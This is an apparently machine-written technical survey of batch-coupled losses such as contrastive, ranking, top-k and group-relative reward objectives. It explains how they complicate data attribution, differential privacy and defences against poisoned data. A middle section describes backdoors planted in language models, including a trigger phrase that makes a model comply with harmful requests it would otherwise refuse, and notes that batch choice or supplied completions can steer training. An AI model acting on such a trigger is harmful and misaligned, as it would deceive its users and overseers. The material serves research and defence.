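# Batch-coupled training objectives and their consequences for data poisoning and attribution

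## Batches, poisoned data and tracing behaviour to training examples

A batch-coupled training objective is a loss function that compares the examples in a training batch with one another, so what a model learns from one example depends on the others in the batch. Developers use such objectives to train models that match pictures to captions, search engine rankers, and language models that learn from rewards on several answers to the same question. This dependence matters for both data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training data to change a model's behaviour, and training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The standard tools for tracing or limiting the effect of a single example were designed for losses that score each example separately.

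### How a model learns from a batch

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function scores that output with a single number, which is higher for worse outputs. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

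Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes too much computation, so trainers draw a small random batch of examples, take one step, and draw again. A batch is the set of training examples that the model processes together in one update. Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*, give 32 to 512 examples as the typical size, though some image models use tens of thousands.

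In a batch of four photographs, a model has to name the animal in each one. The loss function compares each guess with its label, and the tutorial *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) defines the batch loss as the average of the four resulting losses. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the batch gradient is the average of four per-example gradients, each showing how one photograph's loss changes with the parameters. The gradient for a cat photograph depends only on that photograph, its label and the current parameters, so replacing the other three photographs would not change it.

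This makes for easy bookkeeping. *CAPSkip* (2026), a method that saves computation by leaving some examples out of the gradient calculation, relies on it: dropping a set of examples subtracts exactly their gradients from the total, provided the trainer goes on dividing by the original batch size. (Divide by three instead of four after dropping the cat, and the other three gradients each count for a third more. Their directions do not change.)

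Under any loss, examples still affect one another through the model over a whole training run. The cat's gradient depends on the current parameters, which every earlier batch helped to set. Batch coupling is more direct because it acts within a single step, at fixed parameters.

### Labelling a photo and picking a caption

*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) calls a loss decomposable if it splits into individual losses that can each be calculated independently. For training, this means the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on only one example. A common example is training a model to label photos using the average of the losses on each photo.

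In a batch-coupled loss, an example's term, and so its gradient, depends on the other examples in the batch. A common case is matching pictures to their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP this way on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Given a batch of N pictures and their N captions, CLIP had to predict which of the N × N possible pairings were real, whereas an ordinary image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Training increased the similarity of the N true pairs and decreased that of the rest. The batch size was 32,768, so each step compared 32,768 true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

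If a photograph captioned "a dog on a beach" shares a batch with captions describing a bus, a bowl of soup and a cathedral, a half-trained model already finds the right caption easily, so the photograph produces little correction. If "a puppy running on sand" replaces the soup caption, the correction grows and pushes the model to separate two descriptions it had treated as nearly the same, even though the photograph, its caption and the model's parameters are unchanged. The dog's caption also affects the gradients of every other photograph in the batch, because it is a wrong answer for each of them.

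Much of the literature calls such losses non-separable or non-decomposable, though the second label can mislead. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) defines a non-decomposable loss as any function of the parameters and of a list of which objects are present in training, which includes plain sums as a special case. The paper also shows that whether a loss splits depends on what counts as an example. ListMLE, a loss for training search rankers on ordered lists of results, is a sum over queries, so each query has its own gradient. The items within a query do not, because they are ranked against one another. Ordinary attribution tools can therefore trace a ranker's unwanted behaviour to particular queries, but not to particular web pages.

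### Dependence on the dataset, on the batch and on batch statistics

Writers often run together three sorts of dependence that differ in how far the influence of one record reaches.

Some objectives are defined only over the whole dataset. The area under the ROC curve, a common score for classifiers, is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the model scores the positive case higher. A loss that counts misordered pairs therefore needs a ranking of all the items, and each new item adds a comparison with every item of the opposite class. Deng et al. give a medical example, Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as death. It compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that moment, so one patient's record appears in many other patients' loss terms.

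A contrastive loss, such as the one CLIP uses, could work the same way, but in practice the comparison set is whatever batch the sampler drew. In *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguish a global objective, which contrasts each matching pair with every other image in the dataset, from the local loss that trainers compute over a batch. If the loss were a plain sum, the local loss would be a noisy sample of the global one, because a random batch would give the correct gradient on average. But for a coupled loss, as Li and Wu explain, restricting the comparison to a batch changes the function being minimised, and averaging over batches does not necessarily undo that. In *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) prove that the contrastive batch loss is not a constant multiple of the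 full loss, even when averaged over every possible batch of a given size. Under a batch-coupled loss, then, a record's gradient depends on the other records in its batch, even at fixed parameters, and whoever chooses those records has some control over it.

In the remaining kind of dependence, examples can affect one another only through a summary statistic, such as a mean or a standard deviation. The main case in current language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several completions (candidate answers) to one prompt, and a scoring rule gives each a reward. The trainer then computes each completion's group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely in future, and a negative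 one makes it less likely. In a group of eight, a correct answer is strongly reinforced if the other seven are wrong, but not at all if they are also correct, because its reward then equals the mean. This coupling applies only within a group, and a batch can contain many groups. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same advantage rule to teams of models.

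A loss of this sort splits into one term per example again if the summary statistics are held fixed. *B2P-Corr* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this for losses based on correlation, which depend on means and variances over the whole dataset. Trainers commonly substitute the batch's own mean and variance, which makes the loss depend on the batch. *B2P-Corr* instead keeps running estimates of the dataset-wide values and treats them as constants, so each example has its own term.

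Batch statistics can also enter through the network, even when they don't appear in the loss formula. Batch normalisation, a widely used type of layer, rescales the network's internal values by their mean and variance over the batch. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, noted that a training example then no longer produces deterministic values, since they vary with the other examples in the batch. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) adds that gradients flow through those statistics too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual way to keep a trained model from classifying the same image differently depending on its batch, which is to switch to dataset-wide statistics after training. The coupling remains during training, so a photo-labelling loss written as a sum over examples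 is not a sum of separate per-example terms in a network with such layers. People who need true per-example gradients therefore avoid them. In *Differentially Private Optimization for Non-Decomposable Objective Functions*, Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2025) removed the layers from their test network because the standard version does not preserve privacy.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by planting or altering training data. Large language models are vulnerable because developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where outsiders can edit pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and that an attacker could infiltrate them. The crudest attacks, described in the survey *Evolving Safety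 Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), flip labels and make the model worse at everything, which is at least easy to notice.

A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase, a writing style or a faint pattern in an image. It is harder to see because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so routine testing can miss it. Souly and colleagues give the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. In one experiment with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, Souly and colleagues counted how often the switch followed the trigger. They also checked that it did not happen without the trigger or after a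 similar phrase, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the backdoor to meet all three conditions.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) argues that this is useful because datasets are now too large to check by hand, and errors from web scraping and careless labelling end up in the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add two more reasons, which are to select better training data and to credit or pay the people who own the rights to it.

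Attribution methods usually estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between a model trained with an example and one trained without it. Measuring this effect directly would require retraining the model once for every example, which is infeasible for a large language model. An influence function instead estimates it from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

Leave-one-out effects are a problematic target for attribution even with ordinary losses. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes classical attribution as treating training as deterministic, with one dataset leading to one model. Real training shuffles the data at random, so two runs on identical data give different models, and some of an apparent leave-one-out effect may come from the shuffling. Sindlinger and colleagues list this among the reasons to doubt the target, along with its tendency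 to miss the effects of groups of examples. If a dataset holds two copies of a document, removing either one may change nothing, even though the two together taught the model a fact.

Other measures divide each update among the examples in the batch instead of considering the effect of retraining. With these measures, an example's share can depend on the rest of the batch even when the loss is a plain sum. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines shares that add up to the influence of the whole batch, and each share depends on the other examples because the separate changes can reinforce or cancel one another. This dependence comes from the way influence is measured, since the per-example gradients do not change with the rest of the batch.

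### The assumption behind the tools

Tools for attribution, privacy and data cleaning rely on the assumption that each example has its own gradient, which they can weight, clip or remove.

In the derivation Deng and colleagues describe, influence functions put a weight in front of each example's loss term, where one means present and zero means absent, and estimate how the trained model would shift if that weight changed slightly. Differential privacy guarantees that one record changes the distribution of the trained model only by a bounded amount. To achieve this, trainers clip, or shorten, any per-example gradient that exceeds a set length, add up the results and mix in random noise. Kong and colleagues point out that, for a plain sum, adding or removing a record then moves the total by no more than that length. *CAPSkip* removes an example's contribution. The label-checking method in *Find,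 Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) also needs separable gradients, because it compares each example's gradient with the average for its class, after subtracting the example's own part from that average.

The dog's caption does not fit this scheme because it also appears as a wrong answer in every other photograph's term of the batch loss. Deleting the dog's own term leaves the caption in those other terms, and clipping the dog's term does not stop them from changing when the caption is removed from the batch.

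What does an attacker gain if one planted record can alter the gradients of clean records, or if an attack only requires choosing which clean records share a batch? What does an attribution score mean for an example with no gradient of its own? It might measure the effect of deleting the record from the dataset, of deleting one loss term, or of the record's presence in the particular batches it joined, and these effects can differ. What can an auditor verify about which data shaped a model, given the finished model, perhaps a copy of the data, and possibly no log of which examples shared a batch?

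## How each coupled loss ties one example's gradient to the others

The formula that compares records in a batch determines how much one record can change the others' gradients. Under a contrastive loss, adding a record makes another record's gradient larger or smaller. Under a ranking loss, it can reverse the gradient's direction, and under a loss that sorts the batch, it can reduce the gradient to zero.

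### Contrastive losses

Contrastive training turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a shared space. The similarity of two items is the similarity of their embeddings, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. In each comparison, one item is the anchor, its correct partner is the positive, and the other candidates are the negatives.

The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, treats the comparison as a classification problem. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave the model N candidates, one of them the anchor's true partner, and applied the ordinary classification loss to its choice. Later versions first divide each similarity by a temperature τ. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between anchor i and candidate j, and sᵢᵢ that of the true pair, the loss for anchor i is

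Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

The denominator sums over every candidate in the batch, including the positive, so the fraction is the positive's share of that total, called its softmax weight. Candidate j's softmax weight is pᵢⱼ.

To find the gradient, split the logarithm in two:

Lᵢ = −sᵢᵢ/τ + log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

The term −sᵢᵢ/τ changes only with the positive's similarity, at the rate −1/τ. The logarithm of the sum changes with every candidate's similarity, at the rate pᵢⱼ/τ. Adding the two gives

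∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢᵢ = (pᵢᵢ − 1)/τ for the positive, and ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ/τ for each negative.

Gradient descent pulls the true pair together with strength (1 − pᵢᵢ)/τ and pushes each negative away with strength pᵢⱼ/τ. The shares add up to one, so the pull on the positive equals the combined push on the negatives, as Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. An anchor with no negatives therefore has no gradient.

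Suppose the photograph captioned "a dog on a beach" has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption, 0.6 to "a puppy running on sand" and 0.1 to a caption about soup. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives 8, 6 and 1, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 2.7. The softmax weights are then 0.880, 0.119 and 0.001, and the pull on the true pair is 1 − 0.880 = 0.120.

Removing the puppy caption from the batch leaves the dog's caption with a weight of 0.9991, nearly the whole total. The pull falls to 0.0009, about 130 times weaker, though the photograph, its caption and the model are the same as before. (The factor 1/τ multiplies both pulls by ten, which doesn't change their ratio.) Removing the soup caption instead would only reduce the pull from 0.1199 to 0.1192.

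The temperature sets the size of this effect. With the same three similarities at temperature 1, removing the puppy caption would reduce the pull only from 0.57 to 0.33. At 0.07, a popular setting for image models, it would reduce the pull by a factor of about 1,200. Wang and Liu showed that as the temperature approaches zero, only the hardest negative counts, and a model they trained on that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without bound, every negative gets the same push whatever its similarity, so a neighbour no longer rescales another example's gradient. Models trained that way did much worse on later tasks. Performance recovered when Wang and Liu kept only the negatives most similar to each anchor, which restores the dependence on neighbours. Designers therefore cannot simply raise the temperature to remove the coupling, because much of the loss's benefit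 comes from concentrating on hard negatives.

#### One multiplier for the whole row

*Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (Yeh, Hong and colleagues, 2021) shows that 1 − pᵢᵢ, which sets the pull on the positive, multiplies every gradient in the anchor's term, and calls it the negative-positive coupling multiplier. The multiplier is small when all the negatives are easy, so the model learns little even from an informative true pair. It is also small when the true pair is already very close, which limits what the model learns from informative negatives.

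Small batches make this worse because they seldom contain a hard negative. In a trained image model, Yeh and colleagues found multipliers clustering near 0 for small batches and moving towards 1 as the batches grew. The number of candidates matters even when the negatives are all equally hard. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) works through a case in which the positive has similarity C and each of the N − 1 negatives has similarity −C. The gradient's size is then

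(N − 1)(2/τ) / ( (N − 1) + exp(2C/τ) )

At temperature 0.25, with C close to 1, increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 16 makes the gradient about 15 times larger. Changing the batch size therefore also changes how strongly each pair trains the model.

Yeh and colleagues removed the multiplier by deleting the positive term from the denominator. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 56.8% to 61.5% at a batch size of 32, but only from 65.1% to 66.1% at 1,024, which is consistent with small batches suffering most. The fix is still in use. *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans* (2026) describes the same multiplier and correction for a model that translates between kinds of medical scan.

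Despite its name, the decoupled loss does not fully isolate one record from the rest of the batch. The pull on the positive is constant at 1/τ, whatever else the batch contains, but the negatives still share a fixed total push, so removing one increases the push on the others. In the dog example, the soup caption's share of that push is 0.0067 while the puppy caption is present and 1 once it is removed, a 150-fold increase.

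#### Two roles for every pair

The dog photograph has been the anchor so far, but every photograph in a batch serves as an anchor. The similarities form an N × N table with a row for each photograph, a column for each caption, and the true pairs on the diagonal. Each row produces one loss term, and each caption appears in all N rows, once as a positive and N − 1 times as a negative. With CLIP's batch of 32,768, the dog's caption is a negative in 32,767 rows. CLIP also computes the same loss over the columns, with captions as anchors, so each photograph is also a positive once and a negative N − 1 times.

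Its embedding accordingly receives a gradient from every row. If xᵢ is the embedding of photograph i, and the similarity is the product of two embeddings, then the row-wise loss gives caption j the gradient

( (pⱼⱼ − 1)xⱼ + Σ pᵢⱼxᵢ ) / τ, with the sum over all the other photographs i.

Training moves the caption towards its own photograph and away from the others, most strongly away from those for which the model wrongly gave it a high probability. Each weight pᵢⱼ in that sum depends on all the captions in row i. An unrelated third caption can therefore change how strongly the dog's caption moves away from the bus photograph.

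*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) separates a pair's role as a positive from its role as a negative. As a positive, the pair appears in its own loss terms, which can be isolated. As a negative, it appears in the denominators of the other pairs' losses, so removing it completely means deleting a row and a column of the similarity table. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* that adding one record can, for the same reason, change every per-example gradient in the batch, which matters for worst-case privacy guarantees.

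The choice of negatives also affects what the model learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model on short stretches of audio, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from its embeddings. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% of the time when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The model can probably reject negatives more easily when the voices differ, so it learns less about the speech sounds.

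### Ranked lists

A search ranker sorts pages by the score it gives each one for a query. ListMLE treats the correct order as a series of choices. The top page has to beat all the others, then the second page has to beat all those that remain, and so on down to position k. For one query, with f the score and yⱼ the page that belongs in position j, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ log( exp f(yⱼ) / Σₗ exp f(l) )

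where the inner sum covers the pages that positions 1 to j − 1 have not already used up. Each round has the form of an InfoNCE term, with the correct page as the positive and the remaining pages as negatives.

Deng and colleagues write the full loss as a sum of such expressions over queries, so planting a page in one query's results does not change any other query's term during that update. Within a query, the gradient for a page's score is the sum of its softmax weights over all the rounds it takes part in, minus 1 for the round it should win. Each weight depends on the other pages remaining in that round.

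Suppose pages A, B and C belong in that order, and the model ranks them correctly with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then someone adds a page D, which belongs at the bottom but which the model scores at 1.5. A negative number in the table means that training raises the page's score.

| Page | Model's score | Gradient with three pages | Gradient with D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
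| B | 1.0 | −0.02 | −0.49 |
| C | 0.0 | +0.36 | −0.63 |
| D | 1.5 | – | +1.65 |

The push on page C changes from downward to upward and becomes almost twice as strong, even though C itself, its score and its relevance to the query are unchanged. Without D, C was last in the correct order, so the loss could only push its score down. Adding D creates a round in which C should be chosen over D. Because the model wrongly scores D well above C, that round pushes C's score up strongly.

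The split by query also depends on queries and pages being different things. Deng and colleagues mention shop recommendations based on what customers buy together. There, a product is the query in some lists and an item in others, so deleting it removes its own term and also changes every list in which it appeared as an item, much as deleting a caption does under InfoNCE.

### Losses that sort the batch

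Other objectives start with an ordinary loss for each example, sort the losses, and train on only part of the sorted list, usually to change how much the worst cases count. *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (Hu, Ying and colleagues, 2021) explains that a plain average can neglect a small subgroup, while training on the single largest loss makes the model very sensitive to outliers. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise, which is to average the k largest losses in the training dataset.

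*Ordered SGD* (Kawaguchi and Lu, 2019) does the same thing inside each batch. It computes every example's loss and updates the model using only the k examples with the largest losses. Suppose k is 2 and a batch of five examples has losses of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The batch loss is the average of 2.1 and 1.4, so those two examples each contribute half their gradient and the other three contribute nothing. If the example with loss 0.2 is replaced by one with loss 3.0, the top two losses become 3.0 and 2.1, and the example with loss 1.4 no longer contributes, even though its own loss hasn't changed.

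This coupling is cruder than InfoNCE's because an example's neighbours can determine whether it counts, but cannot change the direction of its gradient or give it an intermediate weight. It can also exclude most of the batch. Kawaguchi and Lu lowered k from the whole batch at the start of training to a sixteenth of it once training accuracy reached 99.5%, which leaves only four examples in a batch of 64 contributing to the gradient.

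Which four examples keep their gradients depends on the batch drawn. Kawaguchi and Lu prove that, averaged over random batches, the method minimises a weighted sum of all the losses in the dataset, where an example's weight is the chance that it enters the batch along with fewer than k harder ones. For a large dataset, with k at 4 and batches of 64, an example harder than 98% of the data would keep its gradient in about 96% of the batches it joined, while one harder than 90% of the data would keep it in only 11%. The weights depend on the batch size, so changing it changes the objective as well as the noise.

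The survey by Hu and colleagues classes top-k losses as decomposable. That is fair as a description of the individual loss values, but it does not carry over to the gradients, because membership of the top k depends on everyone's loss. The coupling does at least pass through a single number. Hu, Ying and colleagues use the fact that the sum of the k largest losses is the smallest value, over all choices of a threshold λ, of

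kλ + Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − λ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss of example i. Fix λ, and what remains is a plain sum with one term per example. An example learns about its neighbours only through the cut-off, which sits at the k-th largest loss.

#### Trimmed losses

A trimmed loss instead discards the largest per-example losses, on the assumption that the examples a model fits worst are often mislabelled. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) observed that early in training, models are more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones, both with random label errors and with a planted backdoor of 250 altered images. Their method alternates between selecting the fixed fraction of examples with the lowest current loss and retraining on them. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) keeps 90% of the examples in its experiments.

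A trimmed loss reverses this switching. If it keeps the three smallest of the same five losses, the examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 train the model. Replacing the example at 2.1 with a new one at 0.1 then removes the example at 0.9. A new record therefore needs a low loss to displace another, rather than the high loss it needs under a top-k loss.

Shen and Sanghavi select examples from the whole training set, so their method couples examples across the dataset. Batches are then drawn from the selected examples and used as normal. Trimming within each batch instead couples only the examples in that batch. Hu, Ying and colleagues discard the few largest losses as suspected outliers and average the next largest. An example then loses its gradient if too many others in its batch have larger losses. It may also lose its gradient if too few do, because it may then be discarded as a suspected outlier.

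Trimming, a common defence against bad records, sorts examples by loss and drops the worst, so it needs a separate loss for each example. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) makes this point about ranking losses, where each loss belongs to a comparison between instances. A badly labelled instance spoils many comparisons, and dropping the worst comparisons does not cleanly remove the instance. This makes trimming hard to apply to coupled losses.

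#### Differentiable sorting

Some training objectives depend on an item's rank itself, for instance the position of the right answer in a list of results. An exact rank is useless for gradient descent. Nudging a score usually leaves the rank where it was, so the gradient is zero, and when the rank does change it jumps. Differentiable sorting replaces the rank with a smooth approximation. A simple version starts at 1 and adds, for each other item j, the value of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ that rises from 0 to 1:

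rank(i) ≈ 1 + Σⱼ σ( (sⱼ − sᵢ)/τ )

Here s is an item's score. An item scoring far above i adds almost 1 to i's approximate rank, one far below adds almost 0, and one with the same score adds a half. Every item's score therefore affects every other item's approximate rank, but very unevenly. At temperature 0.1, an item whose score differs from i's by 0.1 has over 4,000 times as much effect on the gradient as one whose score differs by 1. A hard top-k loss switches an item's influence on or off at the cut-off, while this loss varies it gradually and responds mainly to near ties.

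### Rewards compared within a group

In group-relative reinforcement learning (GRPO), a completion with reward rᵢ, in a group whose rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σᵣ, has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σᵣ

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) stresses that this single advantage value multiplies the contribution of every token, or word fragment, in the completion. A positive advantage therefore reinforces the whole text, including parts that had nothing to do with the reward.

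Many systems use rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share q of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct completion an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). Blagoev and colleagues sampled 12 completions per prompt. In a group of 12, a correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.3 if it is the only one, 1 if half the group is correct, and 0.3 if eleven are. The same text with the same reward can therefore be reinforced eleven times more strongly in one group than in another. A wrong answer is penalized most when the other eleven are correct, with an advantage of about −3.3.

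With graded rewards, a completion's advantage can be positive in one group and negative in another, whereas a correct answer's advantage is never negative with all-or-nothing rewards. For example, a completion that earns 0.5 has an advantage of 1.67 when the others in its group earn 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so training makes it more likely. If the others earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its advantage is −1.26 and training makes it less likely. Whoever supplies the other completions can therefore influence both the size and the sign of the advantage, which matters when completions come from different parties, as in the decentralised training that Blagoev and colleagues study.

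Advantages in a group sum to zero. So do the gradients with respect to the similarities in an InfoNCE row and the scores in a ListMLE list, as the last column of the table above shows. A top-k loss lacks this zero-sum property, but its weights still have a fixed sum. In all these losses, a record that takes a larger share changes the shares of the others, and adding a record can have a large effect on another even when the new record's own loss term looks unremarkable.

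### Changing how far the coupling reaches

#### Batch statistics

Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network the way the GRPO advantage rescales rewards. If three images produce values of 2, 4 and 6 at some point in the network, the first two are 1.22 apart after normalisation. Replacing the third image with one that produces 30 shrinks that gap to 0.16, so the later layers receive nearly identical values for the first two images.

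In contrastive training, this second channel can undermine the first. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained a model called MoCo to match two altered copies of the same photograph. With ordinary batch normalisation, the model reached a low loss without learning good embeddings. The researchers suspected that the batch statistics leaked information about which copies belonged together. They fixed this by computing the statistics separately on each processor and shuffling one set of copies between processors, so that the two copies of a photograph were normalised with different images. Each copy's normalisation still depended on the other images on its processor, but the statistics no longer revealed which copies matched.

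#### Memory queues

A contrastive loss needs many negatives, and a processor's memory limits how many fit in a batch. MoCo avoids this limit by keeping a queue of embeddings from earlier batches. At each step it compares the current images with the stored embeddings, then adds the current batch's embeddings to the queue and drops the oldest batch's. Yeh and colleagues give the queue's length as 65,536. With the batch size of 256 that He and colleagues used on ImageNet, an image's embedding stays in the queue for 256 updates.

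MoCo takes negatives only from its queue and adds the current batch to the queue after the comparison, so two images in the same batch never serve as each other's negatives. The loss instead ties each image to the contents of the previous 256 batches. A log of which images shared a batch would not be enough to trace this connection unless it also recorded the order of the batches. The coupling is also one-way, because stored embeddings affect the gradients of new images but receive no gradient themselves.

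Stored embeddings go out of date as the network that made them changes. MoCo computes them with a second copy of the network that changes slowly. Each step sets the copy's parameters to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the values in the network being trained. *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does without the second copy, because after about 3,000 updates embeddings drifted slowly enough for old ones to remain usable. Its memory can hold the entire training set, in which case the coupling reaches every record through slightly stale copies. *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning* (2023) corrects the staleness by adjusting the mean and standard deviation of the stored embeddings, which makes each of them depend on batch-level statistics as well.

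Wang and colleagues also counted how many negative pairs produced any gradient, since their loss ignores negatives below a similarity threshold. The batch supplied fewer than 10 useful negative pairs per update, and the memory supplied about 1,000. In such a system, most of what pushes an image away from its neighbours comes from records outside the current batch, so an auditor who looks only at that batch would not see them.

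#### Smaller groups

A loss can also couple fewer records than the whole batch. Li and colleagues randomly divide each batch into separate groups and compare records only within a group, so each record affects only its own group's loss terms. This leaves fewer negatives for each anchor, and a record alone in its group gets no gradient. Groups of about 4 to 16 records gave the best results in their experiments, but those experiments also added noise for privacy, so this range may not apply to ordinary training.

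#### The pairwise sigmoid loss

InfoNCE couples its candidates through the shared denominator. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed the denominator altogether. Their loss asks a separate yes-or-no question about every combination of a photograph and a caption in the batch: do these two belong together? Let zᵢⱼ be 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, t a scale that plays the part of 1/τ, and b an adjustable offset. Each combination contributes

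−log σ( zᵢⱼ(t·sᵢⱼ + b) )

and the total, divided by the batch size, is the loss. For a true pair the pull has strength 1 − σ(t·s + b), and for a false pair the push has strength σ(t·s + b), in both cases multiplied by t. Neither expression contains any other pair's similarity.

Zhai and colleagues start training with t at 10 and b at −10. Since t = 10 corresponds to a temperature of 0.1, we can use the dog photograph to compare this loss directly with InfoNCE and the decoupled version. The figures omit the common factor of 10 and the sigmoid loss's division by the batch size.

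| Loss | Pull on the dog's caption, before and after removing the puppy caption | Push on the soup caption, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.120, then 0.0009 | 0.0008, then 0.0009 |
| Decoupled | 1, then 1 | 0.0067, then 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.88, then 0.88 | 0.0001, then 0.0001 |

Under the sigmoid loss, removing the puppy caption removes its own push of 0.018 and changes nothing else in the row. Hard negatives still get larger pushes than easy ones, but each push depends on that negative's own similarity to the anchor, not on how it compares with the rest of the batch. This weakens the case that good contrastive training requires coupled weights. Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss clearly beat the softmax loss at batch sizes below 16,000 and that the gap closed as batches grew. When they trained both parts of the model, the sigmoid loss did best at a batch size of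 about 32,000, while the softmax loss needed 98,000 to reach its best result and still did not surpass the sigmoid loss.

Computing a softmax weight requires the whole row of similarities. Because the terms of the sigmoid loss are independent, Zhai and colleagues could split the table of similarities into blocks, process them one at a time, and add up the results, which let them train with batches of a million.

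However, the loss splits by pair, and each training example appears in many pairs. In a batch of N, the dog's photograph is in N of the N² pairs, and so is its caption. The gradients on their embeddings still depend on the rest of the batch, because every other example adds false pairs that include the photograph or the caption. Deleting the dog example therefore removes 2N − 1 terms from the loss. In a batch of 32,768, that is 65,535 terms, only one of which is the example's own true pair.

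## How far a single record can move one training step

The sensitivity of the batch gradient is the most that adding or removing one record can change it, across all possible records and batches. This includes any changes the record causes in other records' gradients. Differentially private training adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity. Sensitivity also limits how far a planted record can shift a training step.

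### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy compares training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained on D′ is in S) + δ

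A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. When δ is zero, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, 2.7 if it is 1, and 22,000 if it is 10. A nonzero δ allows small violations of that limit, and should preferably be less than one divided by the number of records. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that ε is typically below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10.

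DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues' training method, is the clip-and-add-noise procedure described earlier. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, called the clip norm, then adds noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total. The multiplier σ sets the strength of the privacy.

Privacy loss builds up over the steps, but random batches limit it because any one record is absent from most of them. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training takes 10,000 steps. With δ at 0.00001, the whole run has an ε of about 1.26.

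The method assumes a decomposable loss, for which the sensitivity of the sum is C. If C is 1, the sum of 1,000 gradients that point the same way can reach a length of 1,000, while each record contributes at most 1. A larger batch can therefore strengthen the signal without more noise per step for the same σ.

### Clipping a contrastive loss

Adding one pair to a batch of B pairs under InfoNCE can change all B existing gradients. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, but a gradient of length C can still reverse direction, which is a change of 2C. The new pair also adds its own gradient, of length at most C. Li and colleagues therefore bound the total change by (2B + 1)C. For CLIP's batch of 32,768, this bound is 65,537C, compared with C for an ordinary loss.

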